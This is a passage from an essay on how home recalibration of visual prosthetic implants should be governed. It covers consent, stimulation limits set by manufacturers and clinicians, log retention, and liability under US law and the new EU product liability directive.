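Researchers have not yet agreed on how to monitor implants over many years. Xing, Zhang and Tu (2026) argue that no single test can establish long-term safety. They propose collecting the same basic data about every patient from before surgery until the implant is no longer in use, with set steps for investigating any new problem. They say the scheme still needs testing at several hospitals, with input from patients and carers.

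The manufacturer would also have to show that users can manage recalibration safely. In an approval order for another change to Medtronic's deep brain stimulation system, the FDA required the labelling to specify the training or experience practitioners need. Home recalibration software would take over part of the practitioner's work for users who don't have that training.

### Consent, logs and liability

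To give informed consent to recalibration, users must know that their answers provide no information about tissue damage. They should also be told, in a form they can use without sight, that the long-term risk is uncertain, that an update may change what they see, and which data leave the device. A new encoder may need fresh consent, and a user who declines the new encoder should be able to keep the old one for as long as it is safe.

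Some users might reasonably accept a higher risk in return for better vision, but that choice requires an estimate of the risk, which the comparisons cannot provide. Requests to exceed the home range should therefore go to a clinician, and requests to exceed the approved limit should be handled in a clinical trial.

The manufacturer should set the outer limits, because it has the test data and has to justify the limits to the regulator. The clinician can then set a narrower range for each person. Neither the user nor the search should be able to widen the limits or the range.

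The manufacturer needs the full log of requested and delivered stimuli, the user's answers and software versions because it has to investigate faults across all users. The clinic and the user should have copies. Second Sight, which made the Argus II retinal implant, laid off most of its staff in 2020 and left users without reliable repairs or upgrades. If a company that holds the only log fails, doctors could also lose the history of a damaged electrode.

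Responsibility for an injury would depend on its cause. The manufacturer should be responsible for a faulty limit, a bad update or a search that goes outside its constraints, and the clinician for ignoring a clear warning or setting a range carelessly. Users should not be blamed for preferring a harmful stimulus, because they had no way to recognise that it was harmful.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled that full FDA approval of a device blocks lawsuits under state law that would impose different or additional safety requirements. An injured user could still sue if the manufacturer had broken the FDA's own requirements, for example by departing from an approved plan. But if the device had stayed within an approved limit that later proved too high, the user might receive no compensation.

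A new EU product liability directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, is more favourable to users. It treats software as a product and does not require proof of negligence. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. Claims normally expire ten years after the product goes on sale, but the limit is 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A manufacturer that deleted its logs after six months might have no record of the charge its implant had delivered by the time a user makes a claim.
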